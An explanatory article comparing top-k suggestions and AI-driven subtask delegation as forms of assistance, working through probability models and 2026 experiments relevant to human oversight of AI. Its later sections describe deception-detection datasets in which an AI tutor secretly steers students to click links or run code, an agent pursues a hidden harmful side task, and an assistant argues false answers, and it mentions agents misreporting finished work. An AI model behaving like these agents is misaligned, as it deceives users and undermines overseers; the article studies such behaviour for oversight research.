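# Top-k suggestions and subtask delegation: how the form of AI assistance affects human accuracy

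## The two forms of assistance and how their effect is measured

Top-k suggestions and subtask delegation are two ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system can help a person answer a question. With top-k suggestions, the AI shows its k most likely answers, often with a short reason for each, and the person gives the final answer. "Top-2" means the AI shows two answers. Subtask delegation splits a question into smaller ones. The AI answers some, the person answers others, and a final step called recomposition combines the answers. Researchers have long studied how machine advice changes people's decisions, but mostly with systems that recommend a single label. Two 2026 experiments each gave people both forms of assistance on the same questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions about expert knowledge, web facts, long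 texts and deceptive AI behaviour. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used judgements relevant to AI safety, such as whether a household robot should refuse a task.

Much of the interest in AI assistance comes from oversight, where AI developers ask people to check what models write and do, then use the verdicts to train, test and monitor those models. On many of these tasks, the models score higher than lay raters (people without special training in the subject). *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studies one such task, checking whether single sentences from an AI's reply are accurate. A second AI could do the checking instead, but Xu and colleagues note that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it monitors. A human checker adds something only where the human's mistakes differ from the model's,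 and help from the model could reduce that difference.

### One question on four screens

Xu and colleagues give an example from FACTS Search, a set of questions that people can answer by searching the web: "Who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born?" Answering it requires finding the year (1940) and then the winner of that year's American election (Franklin D. Roosevelt). Researchers call each of these steps a hop, and the whole question a multi-hop question.

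In this study, an unassisted person sees the question, a box for the answer and a slider from 0 to 100 for stating confidence. "Unassisted" means only that the person does not have the study's own AI panel. The instructions still let people search the web and even consult other AI tools, provided they did not rely on AI alone.

A single AI answer adds one line to that screen, such as "Harry Truman". The person can accept it or do the research anyway, but the screen doesn't show which of the two facts might be wrong.

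A top-2 list might offer Truman, based on a birth year of 1948 for Pelosi, and Roosevelt, based on 1940. The explanations differ only in the birth year, which the person can check with one search. But if both years are wrong, the person may have two wrong names and some reason to think that one of them must be right.

When the question is split into steps, the person sees a different screen. Step one is to find Pelosi's birth year, and step two is to find the winner of that year's election. If the model has low confidence in the year, it leaves step one to the person, who enters 1940. But the model may have already filled in "Truman" for step two, based on its own guess at the year. The winner then doesn't match the corrected year, and the final answer depends on how the recomposition handles the mismatch.

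Case delegation is simpler because the whole question goes to either the AI or a person. The AI might answer the Pelosi question by itself and leave the next one entirely to a person.

### Who hands work to whom

In ordinary speech, delegation means that a person chooses what work to hand to an AI. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) uses the word in this sense. Its survey asked people how much help they would want from a machine on a given task, with four options: the AI does everything, the AI leads and asks for confirmation, the human leads and the AI offers help, or the human works alone. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) also studied people who could choose which steps of their work to hand to an assistant, and in one condition told them to rely on it as much as possible.

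In the versions of subtask delegation that researchers tested in 2026, the AI delegates steps to the person, rather than the person to the AI. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, a model from OpenAI, splits the question into steps, answers each one and reports a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer. If the confidence is below 0.8, the interface marks the step in orange and requires the person to answer it. The other steps have a green badge, and the person may correct them. GPT-5-mini then uses all the step answers, its own and the person's, to write the final answer in a single call.

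Shi and colleagues built a version that can run for more than one round, which they call iterative subtask delegation. A Google Gemini model states the overall objective, splits the task into steps and answers them. The rater sees the high-confidence answers already filled in, can edit them, and answers the remaining steps. The model then either splits the unresolved steps further or combines the answers it has into a final response for the rater to review. The person does not choose how to split the question in either version.

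When a person delegates, they divide the work according to their sense of their own limits. Here the division depends on the model's confidence instead, so a step that the model answers confidently but wrongly is not handed to the person. If they see that step at all, they see it as already done.

### The design choices

The first decision in designing a list is its length. Xu and colleagues showed two candidates, and Shi and colleagues showed up to three after merging duplicates. A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, but it also gives the person more wrong answers to reject. The length can also vary by question. A conformal prediction set, for example, grows with the model's uncertainty so that it contains the right answer at a chosen rate. On a yes/no question, a list of two covers every possible answer, so the bare list gives the person no information. Any help must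 come from the order, the reasons or the displayed confidence.

Those features can also mislead people. Shi and colleagues put the candidates in random order and withheld the model's confidence, because rank and confidence can push people towards the leading answer. But people then can't see whether the model's confidence in a candidate is 95% or 5%. Reasons give people something to check, as the two birth years did above, but they can also make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. When the prompt asks for a reason for each candidate, as it did in both experiments, the model has to argue even for answers it rates as unlikely.

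A designer must also decide whether people may give an answer that isn't on the list. The top-2 interface of Xu and colleagues kept the same answer field people had without help, so they could type anything or pick any of the question's options. If an interface allows only listed answers, people's accuracy can't exceed the share of questions whose list includes a right answer.

When a question is split into subtasks, the first decision is who splits it, because a bad split can produce subtasks that miss the point of the question before anyone starts answering them. In both experiments, the model did the splitting. Shi and colleagues had it explain how each step relates to the overall objective, to guard against steps that drift away from it.

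The confidence threshold determines how much work reaches the person, and its meaning depends on how the confidence is obtained. GPT-5-mini gave its confidence directly as a number. Shi and colleagues had the model answer each step several times and used the share of answers that matched the most common one. If four out of five answers match, the confidence is 0.8. This method gives a wrong answer full confidence if the model repeats it all five times.

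Pre-filled answers are AI answers already entered in the field for a step, which the person can change or leave. They save work, but they also mean that doing nothing counts as agreement. Xu and colleagues say at one point that their participants answered subtasks without viewing model answers. That can be true only of the model's answer to the whole question, since their interface showed the model's proposed answer to every step.

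The method of recomposition affects what an experiment measures more than any other design choice. When the model alone writes the final answer, as with GPT-5-mini, "human accuracy with delegation" measures the accuracy of a joint answer that the person never saw or approved. A rater who reviews the combined answer can still catch a bad combination. A list of suggestions avoids this problem because the person always answers last.

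### Measuring accuracy

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and it can be measured in two ways when several people answer each question. Individual accuracy is the share of all responses that are correct. Majority accuracy is the share of questions for which the most common answer is correct, and it is usually higher because scattered mistakes are outvoted.

If a question has two possible answers and each person independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote of three people is right about 65% of the time and a vote of seven about 71%. A comparison between conditions is therefore fair only if the panels are the same size. In Shi and colleagues' study, older data had raised the unassisted panel on one question set to 7.26 responses per question, compared with about 3.15 with assistance. The unassisted condition looked stronger only because more people had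 voted, so they removed the older responses. Voting also corrects fewer errors when people have read the same wrong suggestion, because they are then more likely to make the same mistake.

Overall accuracy, counted either way, doesn't separate the questions the AI gets right from those it gets wrong, the distinction that matters most for oversight. Shi and colleagues therefore also report people's accuracy on each group. They measure opportunity, the share of all questions that the human gets right and the AI gets wrong, and risk, the share that the AI gets right and the human gets wrong. Adding opportunity to the AI's own accuracy gives oracle accuracy, the score of a hypothetical chooser that always picks a correct answer when the human or the AI has one.

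An invented example shows how these can move in opposite directions. Let the AI answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| People right on the 60 questions the AI gets right | 36 | 48 |
| People right on the 40 questions the AI gets wrong | 20 | 12 |
| People right overall | 56 | 60 |
| Opportunity | 20 | 12 |
| Risk | 24 | 12 |
| Oracle accuracy | 80 | 72 |

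Help has raised the people's score by four points, but it has also cut the number of AI errors they could correct from 20 to 12 and lowered the best score that any combination of human and AI answers could reach. The people have become more accurate by becoming more like the AI. This benefits a person working alone, but it makes people less useful to someone who already has the AI's answers and wants a check on them, a loss that the overall score doesn't show.

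Splitting cases by whether the AI was right or wrong depends on which of its answers is used. Xu and colleagues used the most common of 20 responses from GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues compared people with the model's standalone answers, which can differ from the advice shown to raters. "Accuracy where the AI is wrong" therefore only approximates accuracy where the advice was wrong.

### Reliance and complementarity

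Overreliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, as when a programmer accepts suggested code that contains a security hole. Underreliance is rejecting the AI's answer when it is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who turns down an accurate AI diagnosis. Both terms describe behaviour, not feelings, since a person can distrust a system and still follow it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts delegating a decision that one should have kept as overreliance.

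If a person and an AI give the same wrong answer, the person may have copied the AI or may have made the same mistake alone. Researchers usually use a two-step design to tell these apart, in which people answer first, then see the advice and can revise their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, and 20 used this design. Four, some of which used both designs, showed the advice from the start. Recording a first answer lets researchers ignore the cases where the person and the AI already agreed. They can then measure how often people who began wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who began right kept their answer despite incorrect advice.

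In the two 2026 comparisons, participants saw the help from the start. This design cannot show whether an individual changed an answer, so reliance is inferred from the difference between assisted and unassisted responses to the same questions. Its advantage is that participants do not have to commit to an answer first, which may itself change how people treat advice and which most tools outside the laboratory do not require.

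Reliance is also harder to measure when the AI gives a list. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that the standard measures assume one recommendation, which a person accepts or rejects, whereas a language model may argue for both sides. If a list gives a wrong answer first and the right answer second, and the person picks the first, this counts as overreliance when the AI's advice is taken to be its leading answer. It counts as underreliance when the advice is taken to be the whole list, because the person passed over the right answer. Xu and colleagues use both standards. For their statistical test, they sort questions by whether the model's majority answer was right, but when they interpret individual questions, they count the advice as accurate if either suggestion was right.

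Complementarity means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. If a person scores 70%, an AI 80% and the pair 85%, the pair shows complementarity. If the pair scores 75%, the AI has helped the person, but the AI alone would have been more accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls an improvement over the unaided human "augmentation" and reserves "complementarity" for outperforming both the human and the AI.

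### Routing and the model's confidence

A human and an AI can also reach complementarity without any assistance through routing, which means choosing for each question whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. Several papers call this hybridization. A simple rule is to use the AI's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and the human's otherwise. Routing resembles case delegation, except that both the human and the AI may already have answered when the choice is made. Routing can also be combined with assistance, since the human may have seen a list of suggestions before answering.

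Every rule of this sort depends on the calibration and discrimination of the model's confidence. Calibration is whether stated confidence matches average accuracy, and discrimination is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and assigns 70% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so a router can't use its confidence to choose which 30 answers to replace. A second model, also right on 70, assigns 95% to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one. Its calibration is poor, with an average confidence of 93.5%, but any threshold between 90% and 95% separates all its mistakes from its right answers.

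Common scores can rank these two models in the wrong order for routing. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.21 and the second about 0.24. But the second can be corrected by mapping 95% to 100% and 90% to 0%, while no rescaling can separate the first model's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence. AUROC, a standard measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for the first model, which is chance, and 1 for the second.

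The threshold in subtask delegation has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It sends the person the steps that the model gets wrong only if the model's confidence drops on those steps.

Pooling easy and hard question sets can also inflate a confidence score's AUROC. If a model's confidence is high throughout an easy set and low throughout a hard one, the AUROC over both sets will be high, even if confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers within either set. In one of their analyses, Shi and colleagues therefore computed AUROC within each question set and then averaged the results.

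## What simple models predict about lists and split tasks

Only experiments can measure how much a list or a split task helps people, but simple probability can show what the help depends on and why the same interface might raise accuracy on one set of questions and lower it on another.

### The best length for a list

Suppose an AI shows a person k candidate answers. Call the chance that the list contains the right answer C. When the right answer is on the list, the person gives it with probability s. When it is missing, the person can still find it alone, with probability r. Every question falls into one case or the other, so the two contributions add up:

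accuracy = C·s + (1 − C)·r

With a single suggestion, 1 − s is the rate of underreliance, the share of people who were shown the right answer but gave another. The error rate 1 − r includes both people who accepted the wrong suggestion, which is overreliance, and people who rejected it but made a different mistake.

As a list grows, C rises or stays the same, but s usually falls. r tends to fall as well, partly because someone with three plausible candidates has less reason to look for a fourth, and partly because the questions that defeat a longer list are harder. In this invented example, the best list has two answers:

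| List length (k) | C | s | r | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

The second candidate is worth adding because it raises C by a third and lowers s by only about a tenth. The third raises C by only a tenth and lowers s by 13%. For people who can easily check each candidate, s stays high, so they can use a longer list.

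To find out whether the list helped at all, we need the same people's accuracy without it. Say that on questions whose list contains the right answer they would have scored u₁ unaided, and on the other questions u₀. The change in accuracy is then

C·(s − u₁) − (1 − C)·(u₀ − r)

For the list of two in the table, u₁ = 0.60 and u₀ = 0.40. The list adds 20 points where it contains the right answer and subtracts 5 where it doesn't, so accuracy rises from 56% to 71%. If people reacted to the list in the same way on a harder set of questions, where C is only 0.30, it would add 7.5 points and subtract 17.5, so accuracy would fall by 10 points. An interface that helps on one question set can therefore lower accuracy on another, even if people treat its suggestions the same way.

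The formula is only bookkeeping. It holds for any list, and it can't predict s or r, which depend on how people choose.

### Two noisy rankings

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) model that choice in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*. One of n items is the best, such as the correct label for a medical record. An algorithm ranks all the items and shows the person its top k. The person has their own ranking and picks the item they rank highest among those k. They can't choose anything outside the list, so r is zero. Working alone, the algorithm and the person would each pick their own top item.

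Both rankings contain errors. In the main version of the theory, the rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard way to describe noisy rankings. The correct order is the most likely one, and each pair of items in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by e^(−φ). A higher φ means a more accurate ranking, and at φ = 0 all orders are equally likely. With three items and φ = 1, a ranking puts the best item first 66.5% of the time.

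Let the person and the algorithm both have φ = 1, and let the algorithm show two of the three items. The formulas then give these results:

| Items on the list | How often | Person then picks the best item |
|---|---|---|
| Best and second-best | 66.5% | 73.1% |
| Best and worst | 24.5% | 84.4% |
| Second-best and worst | 9.0% | never |

Here C is 0.910 and s is 0.761, so the pair is right 69.3% of the time, compared with 66.5% for either judge alone. The pair achieves complementarity even though the two judges are equally accurate and never exchange reasons.

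Having a person choose from an algorithm's list works because each can remove the other's mistake. Suppose the algorithm ranks the worst item first and the best item second, while the person ranks the second-best item first and the best item second. Each would choose wrongly alone. But the algorithm's list leaves out the second-best item, and the person then chooses the best item over the worst.

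The list can also reduce accuracy, when the algorithm ranks the best item first but the person picks the other one. Donahue and colleagues match every rescue with one such failure by swapping the best item and the algorithm's top item in both rankings. There are therefore as many failures as rescues, and the person and algorithm can gain from working together only if the rescues are more probable. With a list of two, the swap removes exactly one misordered pair from the algorithm's ranking and adds at least one to the person's. So if the person and algorithm are equally accurate and err independently, no rescue is less probable than its matching failure, and some are more probable. Under these conditions, a list of two always helps when there are more than two items. Song, Shahkar and colleagues extended the result to every list longer than one item and shorter than the full set in *Human-AI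 Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025).

For a person who is right 66.5% of the time, the three-item formulas give complementarity if the algorithm's own accuracy is between about 58.7% and 70.4%. The person can gain from an algorithm nearly 8 points worse, but an algorithm more than 4 points better would do best alone. The range is uneven because the person makes the final choice. A better algorithm puts the best item on the list more often, but C is already 0.91 and can't rise much. In a plain-language summary of the work, Donahue (2023) concludes that complementarity will probably be very hard to achieve in many of the places that use algorithms, because the algorithms there already outperform people.

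All this assumes that the algorithm's order doesn't influence the person's. In practice, people tend to favour whatever is at the top of a list. Donahue and colleagues represent this anchoring with a weight between 0 (no anchoring), where the person's errors scatter around the correct order as before, and 1 (full anchoring), where they scatter around the algorithm's order even if it is wrong. With full anchoring, the pair is always less accurate than the algorithm alone, regardless of the list's length or the person's skill. In the three-item example, full anchoring lowers the pair's accuracy from 69.3% to 55.2%.

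That result depends on how the theory models anchoring. Someone who took the top item every time would match the algorithm's 66.5%. The anchored person in this theory sometimes picks another item, but has no knowledge of their own to guide the choice. Because the algorithm's first choice is right more often than its second, these switches lower accuracy on average. In simulations with five items, partly anchored people could still form a complementary pair with the algorithm if the anchoring was weak or the list was short. With stronger anchoring, the best list length could be one, which in this theory means letting the algorithm decide. Shuffling the candidates, as Shi and colleagues did, removes the cue from their order, though a more persuasive explanation could still reveal which candidate the algorithm ranked first.

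The table also shows that people choose better when the best item appears beside the worst one (84.4%) than beside the second-best (73.1%). Song and colleagues study this effect with an example in which Alice picks the best of three routes 90% of the time and otherwise picks the second-best. A map application that offers her only the best and worst routes raises her accuracy to 100%. If only the best item has value, the most helpful algorithm ranks it first and the others from worst to second-best. Applying this order to the three-item example leaves the algorithm's own accuracy at 66.5% but raises the accuracy of the person and algorithm together from 69.3% to 74.0%.

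The second candidate in a language model's top-2 list is often the most tempting wrong answer. To pair the right answer with a harmless wrong one instead, a designer would have to know which answer is right. The reason to show a second candidate is that it is sometimes right when the first is wrong.

The theory differs from real top-k interfaces in three important ways. First, its whole benefit comes from barring the person from choosing items outside the list. An unanchored person who could choose freely would pick their own favourite and score 66.5% again, and the interface of Xu and colleagues let people type any answer. Second, the person in the theory learns nothing from the list, whereas the explanations for the Pelosi question showed the person which birth year to check. Third, the theory assumes that both rankings scatter around the truth, so the right answer is always the most likely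 to rank first. That assumption fails when a model is confidently wrong about a whole class of questions, which is where a human check would be most useful.

### Multiplying accuracy across steps

The simplest assumption about split tasks is that the final answer is right only if every step is right. If errors at different steps are also independent, the overall accuracy is the product of the step accuracies. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the accuracy for N steps that each fail with probability ε as (1 − ε)^N, which is always below e^(−εN). With twenty steps and a 5% error rate at each, the final answer is therefore right less than 37% of the time.

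Consider a question with nine steps. The AI is 94% accurate on seven of them and 55% accurate on the other two. These proportions are realistic, since the questions in Xu and colleagues' study split into 8.86 steps on average and 20% of the steps went to people. If the AI answers everything, its accuracy is

0.94⁷ × 0.55² ≈ 0.20

If a person takes over the two uncertain steps and gets each right 80% of the time, it becomes

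0.94⁷ × 0.80² ≈ 0.42

The person answered two of the nine steps and more than doubled the accuracy. But the other seven steps are all correct only 65% of the time, so overall accuracy couldn't exceed 65% even if the person made no mistakes. The AI might also do better by answering the whole question itself. If it is right half the time that way, then splitting the question and adding a person has lowered accuracy from 50% to 42%.

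Multiplying success rates describes AI agents' results on long tasks better than it describes people's. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) examined results that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, had collected on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. A constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the agents' results roughly as well as METR's more complex curve. Under that rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. People's success fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took twelve hours, well above what the rule predicts. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, though averaging people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

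Newer agents' results have differed much more from the rule's predictions. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 connected subtasks that involved calls to web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. Multiplying the models' success rates on the single subtasks predicts that they would complete 41.4% of the 20-step chains, but they completed 74.4%. One likely reason is that the grading checked only the last step and the earlier steps that later work depended on, so a chain could succeed with a mistake in it. The other likely reason is that the errors weren't independent, since a model that could handle the early part of a chain could usually handle the rest.

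#### Correlated errors and redundant steps

Correlation between step failures can change the predicted accuracy a great deal, even when the accuracy of each step stays the same. In the nine-step example with human help, predicted accuracy is 0.42 if the steps fail independently. It drops to 0.18 if no two steps fail on the same question. If the failures fall on the same questions, it can reach 0.80, the accuracy of the weakest step.

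One error can also cause another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. When errors are linked this way, correcting an early one is more valuable, but only if the later steps, such as the pre-filled "Truman" in the Pelosi example, are then updated.

Redundancy makes the person's help less valuable. Suppose either of the two uncertain steps is enough, perhaps because they look up the same fact in two different sources, and the right result is recognisable. The AI alone then reaches 0.65 × (1 − 0.45²) ≈ 0.52, and the person's help raises this only to 0.62. Repeated attempts at one step have a similar effect. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the success rate over r independent tries as 1 − (1 − δ)^r, where δ is the probability of success on each try. Two tries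 at 55% give almost 80%, the person's success rate in the example. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, a second try adds nothing, while a person with different blind spots might still get the step right. Correlated errors therefore remove the benefit of a backup, although they help when every step in a chain must be right.

#### The missing step and the final answer

Even nine correct steps don't guarantee a correct final answer, because something still has to combine them. Let P be the chance that every step is right. Let q be the chance that the final answer is right when they all are, and v the chance that it is right when at least one step is wrong. Then

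accuracy = q·P + v·(1 − P)

This has the same form as the list formula, with the full set of correct steps in place of a list that contains the right answer. If q and v stay the same, a person who raises P from 0.20 to 0.42 raises the final accuracy by 0.22 × (q − v). With q = 0.9 and v = 0.1, the 22-point rise in P increases final accuracy by about 18 points. With q = 0.6 and the same v, the gain is about 11 points. If the model that writes the final answer does not use the step answers, q equals v and the person's work does not change the final accuracy.

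The same thing happens when the split leaves out the step that decides the question. Xu and colleagues found this with questions about whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The model produced subtasks about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about the AI's conduct. A person could answer all of these subtasks correctly and be no closer to the right final answer. Multiplying step accuracies can't reveal this failure, because it assumes the steps are the right ones.

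Agents can also finish the work and then report it wrongly. Wan and colleagues counted 219 failed runs on the 20-step chains. In 169 of them, the agent passed every check on the work itself and failed only on the answer it returned. Two of the nine simulated environments accounted for 167 of these 169, so the problem seems to depend on the kind of task. Still, these failures suggest that a person's time may sometimes be better spent reviewing the final answer than filling in uncertain steps.

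Multiplication also leaves out what the person could learn by seeing the whole problem. Someone who works through a question from start to finish may notice that a later result makes an earlier one impossible. A person who receives only two steps out of context is less likely to notice such conflicts, and so may be less accurate on those steps than if they had worked through the full question.

### Choosing between human and AI answers

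The models so far describe how a person and an AI produce one answer together. If each gives a separate answer, a router can choose between them, and the possible gain depends on how their mistakes overlap. Shi and colleagues write H = 1 when the human is right and A = 1 when the AI is right, with 0 for wrong. In this notation, opportunity and risk are

Ω = Pr(H = 1, A = 0)
R = Pr(H = 0, A = 1)

On every question, both are right, only the human is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong. Let B be the share on which both are right. Human accuracy is then B + Ω, and AI accuracy is B + R. An oracle router fails only when both are wrong, so its accuracy is

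B + R + Ω = Pr(A = 1) + Ω

The better of the two sources scores B plus the larger of Ω and R. Subtracting that from the oracle's accuracy leaves the smaller of the two:

gain over the better source = min(Ω, R)

If the AI is more accurate than the human, Ω is smaller than R and limits the gain. In Shi and colleagues' data, for instance, Ω was 12.7% and R was 15.5% for unassisted raters paired with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

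Two accuracy scores alone can't give Ω. If a human and an AI each score 60%, they might fail on exactly the same questions, which leaves no gain at all, or never fail together, in which case an oracle would be right every time. Shi and colleagues measure the overlap with excess joint error, which is how often both are wrong beyond what independent errors would produce:

E = Pr(H = 0, A = 0) − Pr(H = 0)·Pr(A = 0)

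This is the covariance of the two kinds of error. It is zero when the errors are independent and positive when they overlap more than chance would produce. The AI's errors consist of those the human shares and those the human would correct, so Ω = Pr(A = 0) − Pr(H = 0, A = 0). Substituting E gives

Ω = Pr(H = 1)·Pr(A = 0) − E

and the same steps for risk give

R = Pr(H = 0)·Pr(A = 1) − E

Assistance can therefore change Ω in two ways. It can make people more accurate, which raises the first term, and it can make their errors more like the AI's, which raises E. The invented example in the previous section had an AI that was right on 60 questions out of 100, and assistance that raised people's accuracy from 56% to 60%:

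| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Both wrong | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Both wrong if errors were independent | 0.176 | 0.16 |
| Excess joint error (E) | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| Opportunity (Ω) | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Gain over the better source | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The four extra points of human accuracy added only 1.6 points of opportunity, because a human's right answer is an opportunity only on the 40% of questions that the AI gets wrong. The rise in E removed 9.6 points. This trade-off gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI were right 90% of the time, four extra points of human accuracy would add only 0.4 points of opportunity, and even a slight increase in shared errors would cancel that.

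Real routers make mistakes, which complicates the case against assistance. Suppose a router switches to the human on a fraction t of the opportunity questions and a fraction f of the risk questions. Compared with using the AI alone, it gains t·Ω − f·R. In the example, this is 20t − 24f points without help and 12t − 12f with help, so the unassisted answers are better only if t is more than 1.5 times f. A router that can barely tell the two kinds of question apart does better with the assisted answers, because help has halved the number of correct AI answers that a bad switch could replace with wrong ones. The loss of opportunity matters most to someone who has a good way of spotting the AI's errors, or expects to have one later.

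Oracle accuracy limits only methods that choose between two existing answers. A person who reads the AI's reasoning might find a right answer that neither would have given alone, so assistance could exceed the oracle score of the unassisted pair. Ω and R also count every mistake equally. In oversight, approving a dangerous plan usually does more harm than rejecting a safe one, so a change that affects neither number could still make oversight better or worse.

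## The first direct comparison: nine question sets and lay raters

In May 2026, Xu and colleagues published the first experiment to test both forms of assistance on the same questions. Jain and colleagues had found that combining human and AI fact-checking ratings according to the AI's confidence gave better results than either alone, and Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether this would carry over to other tasks. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources and gave them to GPT-5-mini and to 420 unassisted people. On a small set of questions where the model was least confident, 46 people worked with top-2 lists and 59 with subtask delegation.

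### The questions and the raters

Six of the sources test knowledge and reasoning. FACTS Search (300 questions) and SimpleQA Verified (300) contain factual questions, QuALITY (300) has questions about long stories, and BIG-Bench (387) covers many kinds of reasoning puzzle. GPQA Diamond (146) and Humanity's Last Exam (147) contain questions that normally need an expert. GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, so people could add almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore dropped that source from their comparisons, which left 1,586 questions.

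The other three sources test whether people can spot a deceptive AI. The rater reads a transcript and says whether the assistant's behaviour is suspicious. In Hidden Agenda (100 transcripts), an AI tutor secretly tries to get a student to click a link, run some code or find an email address. In SHADE-Arena (106), an AI agent does routine office work while pursuing a harmful side task. In Web of Lies (100), an assistant argues for false answers. About a third of the transcripts are innocent controls.

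In SHADE-Arena, a transcript counts as deceptive if the agent completed the side task, and as innocent if it completed only the official one. An agent that tried to sabotage its work and failed could therefore count as innocent, and a rater who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. This may partly explain why unassisted majorities scored only 42.2% on SHADE-Arena, worse than random guessing.

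The raters came from a pool of people on Prolific, a recruitment platform, who had experience evaluating AI models. They weren't experts in the subjects of the questions. They earned £15 an hour and on average answered 18 questions in 53 minutes, about three minutes per question, even though some questions came with a full-length story and others with a problem in organic chemistry. On the 952 questions that Xu and colleagues reserved for testing, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, individual raters 43.5%, and majority votes of three raters 49.9%. Chemists given an hour might have done far better on the chemistry questions, so these figures don't measure what people in general can add to a model.

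### How 191 questions became 122

GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and gave a confidence score each time. Xu and colleagues averaged the scores from the responses that gave the most common answer. They then rescaled the average using isotonic regression, which matches confidence to observed accuracy without reversing the order of any two scores.

From each source they took the 10% of questions with the lowest confidence, or 20% for BIG-Bench. Removing four questions with incomplete data left 191. They later found that they had broken ties inconsistently, which affected 14 questions. Correcting this would have changed the selection and required new raters, so they reported the original results.

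The results cover only 122 of the 191 questions. Xu and colleagues used the other 69, along with 40% of the full set, to fit the rescaling and choose the routing thresholds. Scoring a threshold on the same questions used to choose it would overstate its performance.

Choosing the lowest-confidence questions within each source picked out hard questions on knowledge and reasoning, but not on deception. On the knowledge and reasoning questions, GPT-5-mini was right on 68% of the full test set but only 30% of the low-confidence subset. On the deception questions, it was right on 73% of the full test set and on 14 of the 17 low-confidence questions (82%).

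### What the assisted raters did

Raters with top-2 lists saw GPT-5-mini's two candidates and its reasons, then answered in the same way as unassisted raters. Xu and colleagues let the model search the web and run code to produce the lists. The model seems to have given its standalone answers without these tools, since they describe the comparison as one with an AI that has only the knowledge from its training. If so, the AI that advised the raters had tools that the AI they were compared with lacked.

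Raters with delegation had to answer the subtasks on which GPT-5-mini's confidence was below 0.8 and could correct its answers to the rest, but they never reviewed the final answer that the model put together. The model's average confidence was 0.94 on the subtasks it kept and 0.55 on those it passed on. Raters had to answer 48.6% of the subtasks on FACTS Search, 2.3% on SHADE-Arena and 0.5% on QuALITY, so the "human" answer on QuALITY under delegation was nearly always GPT-5-mini's own work, split into subtasks.

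Xu and colleagues recruited the three groups of raters separately and do not describe assigning raters to groups at random. Each question received three responses, which works out to about a dozen answers from each of the 46 top-2 raters, so a few unusually careful or careless people could shift the results.

### The overall scores

On the 122 test questions, the scores were as follows:

| | Unassisted | Top-2 | Delegation | GPT-5-mini alone |
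|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual responses | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% | 37.7% |
| Majority answers | 35.2% | 38.5% | 29.5% | 37.7% |

Top-2 assistance raised individual accuracy by almost ten points, while delegation lowered it by two and lowered majority accuracy by nearly six. Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that both methods improve human accuracy on these questions, but their results table contradicts this for delegation.

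They also report in their summary that people with top-2 lists surpassed the AI alone. The margin is 0.6 points for individuals, or about two responses out of 366, and one question out of 122 for majorities. The model's 37.7% comes from a vote among 20 responses, which makes it a demanding standard for an individual rater and a more natural one for a panel. In both comparisons, the lists brought people up to about the model's level.

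Voting also reduced the benefit of the lists, from 9.8 points to 3.3. A vote may already have removed some of the mistakes that the lists would have prevented. Raters who saw the same two candidates may also have made more of the same mistakes. With the lists, individual correct answers on FACTS Search rose from 19 to 22 out of 60, but correct majority answers fell from 9 to 6 out of 20.

### The ranking depends on 17 questions

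The published percentages hide how few questions stand behind each one. Converted back into questions with a correct majority answer, they give this table:

| Source | Questions | Unassisted | Top-2 | Delegation | GPT-5-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
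| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Knowledge and reasoning** | **105** | **34** | **34** | **36** | **32** |
| Hidden Agenda | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| SHADE-Arena | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Web of Lies | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| **Deception** | **17** | **9** | **13** | **0** | **14** |
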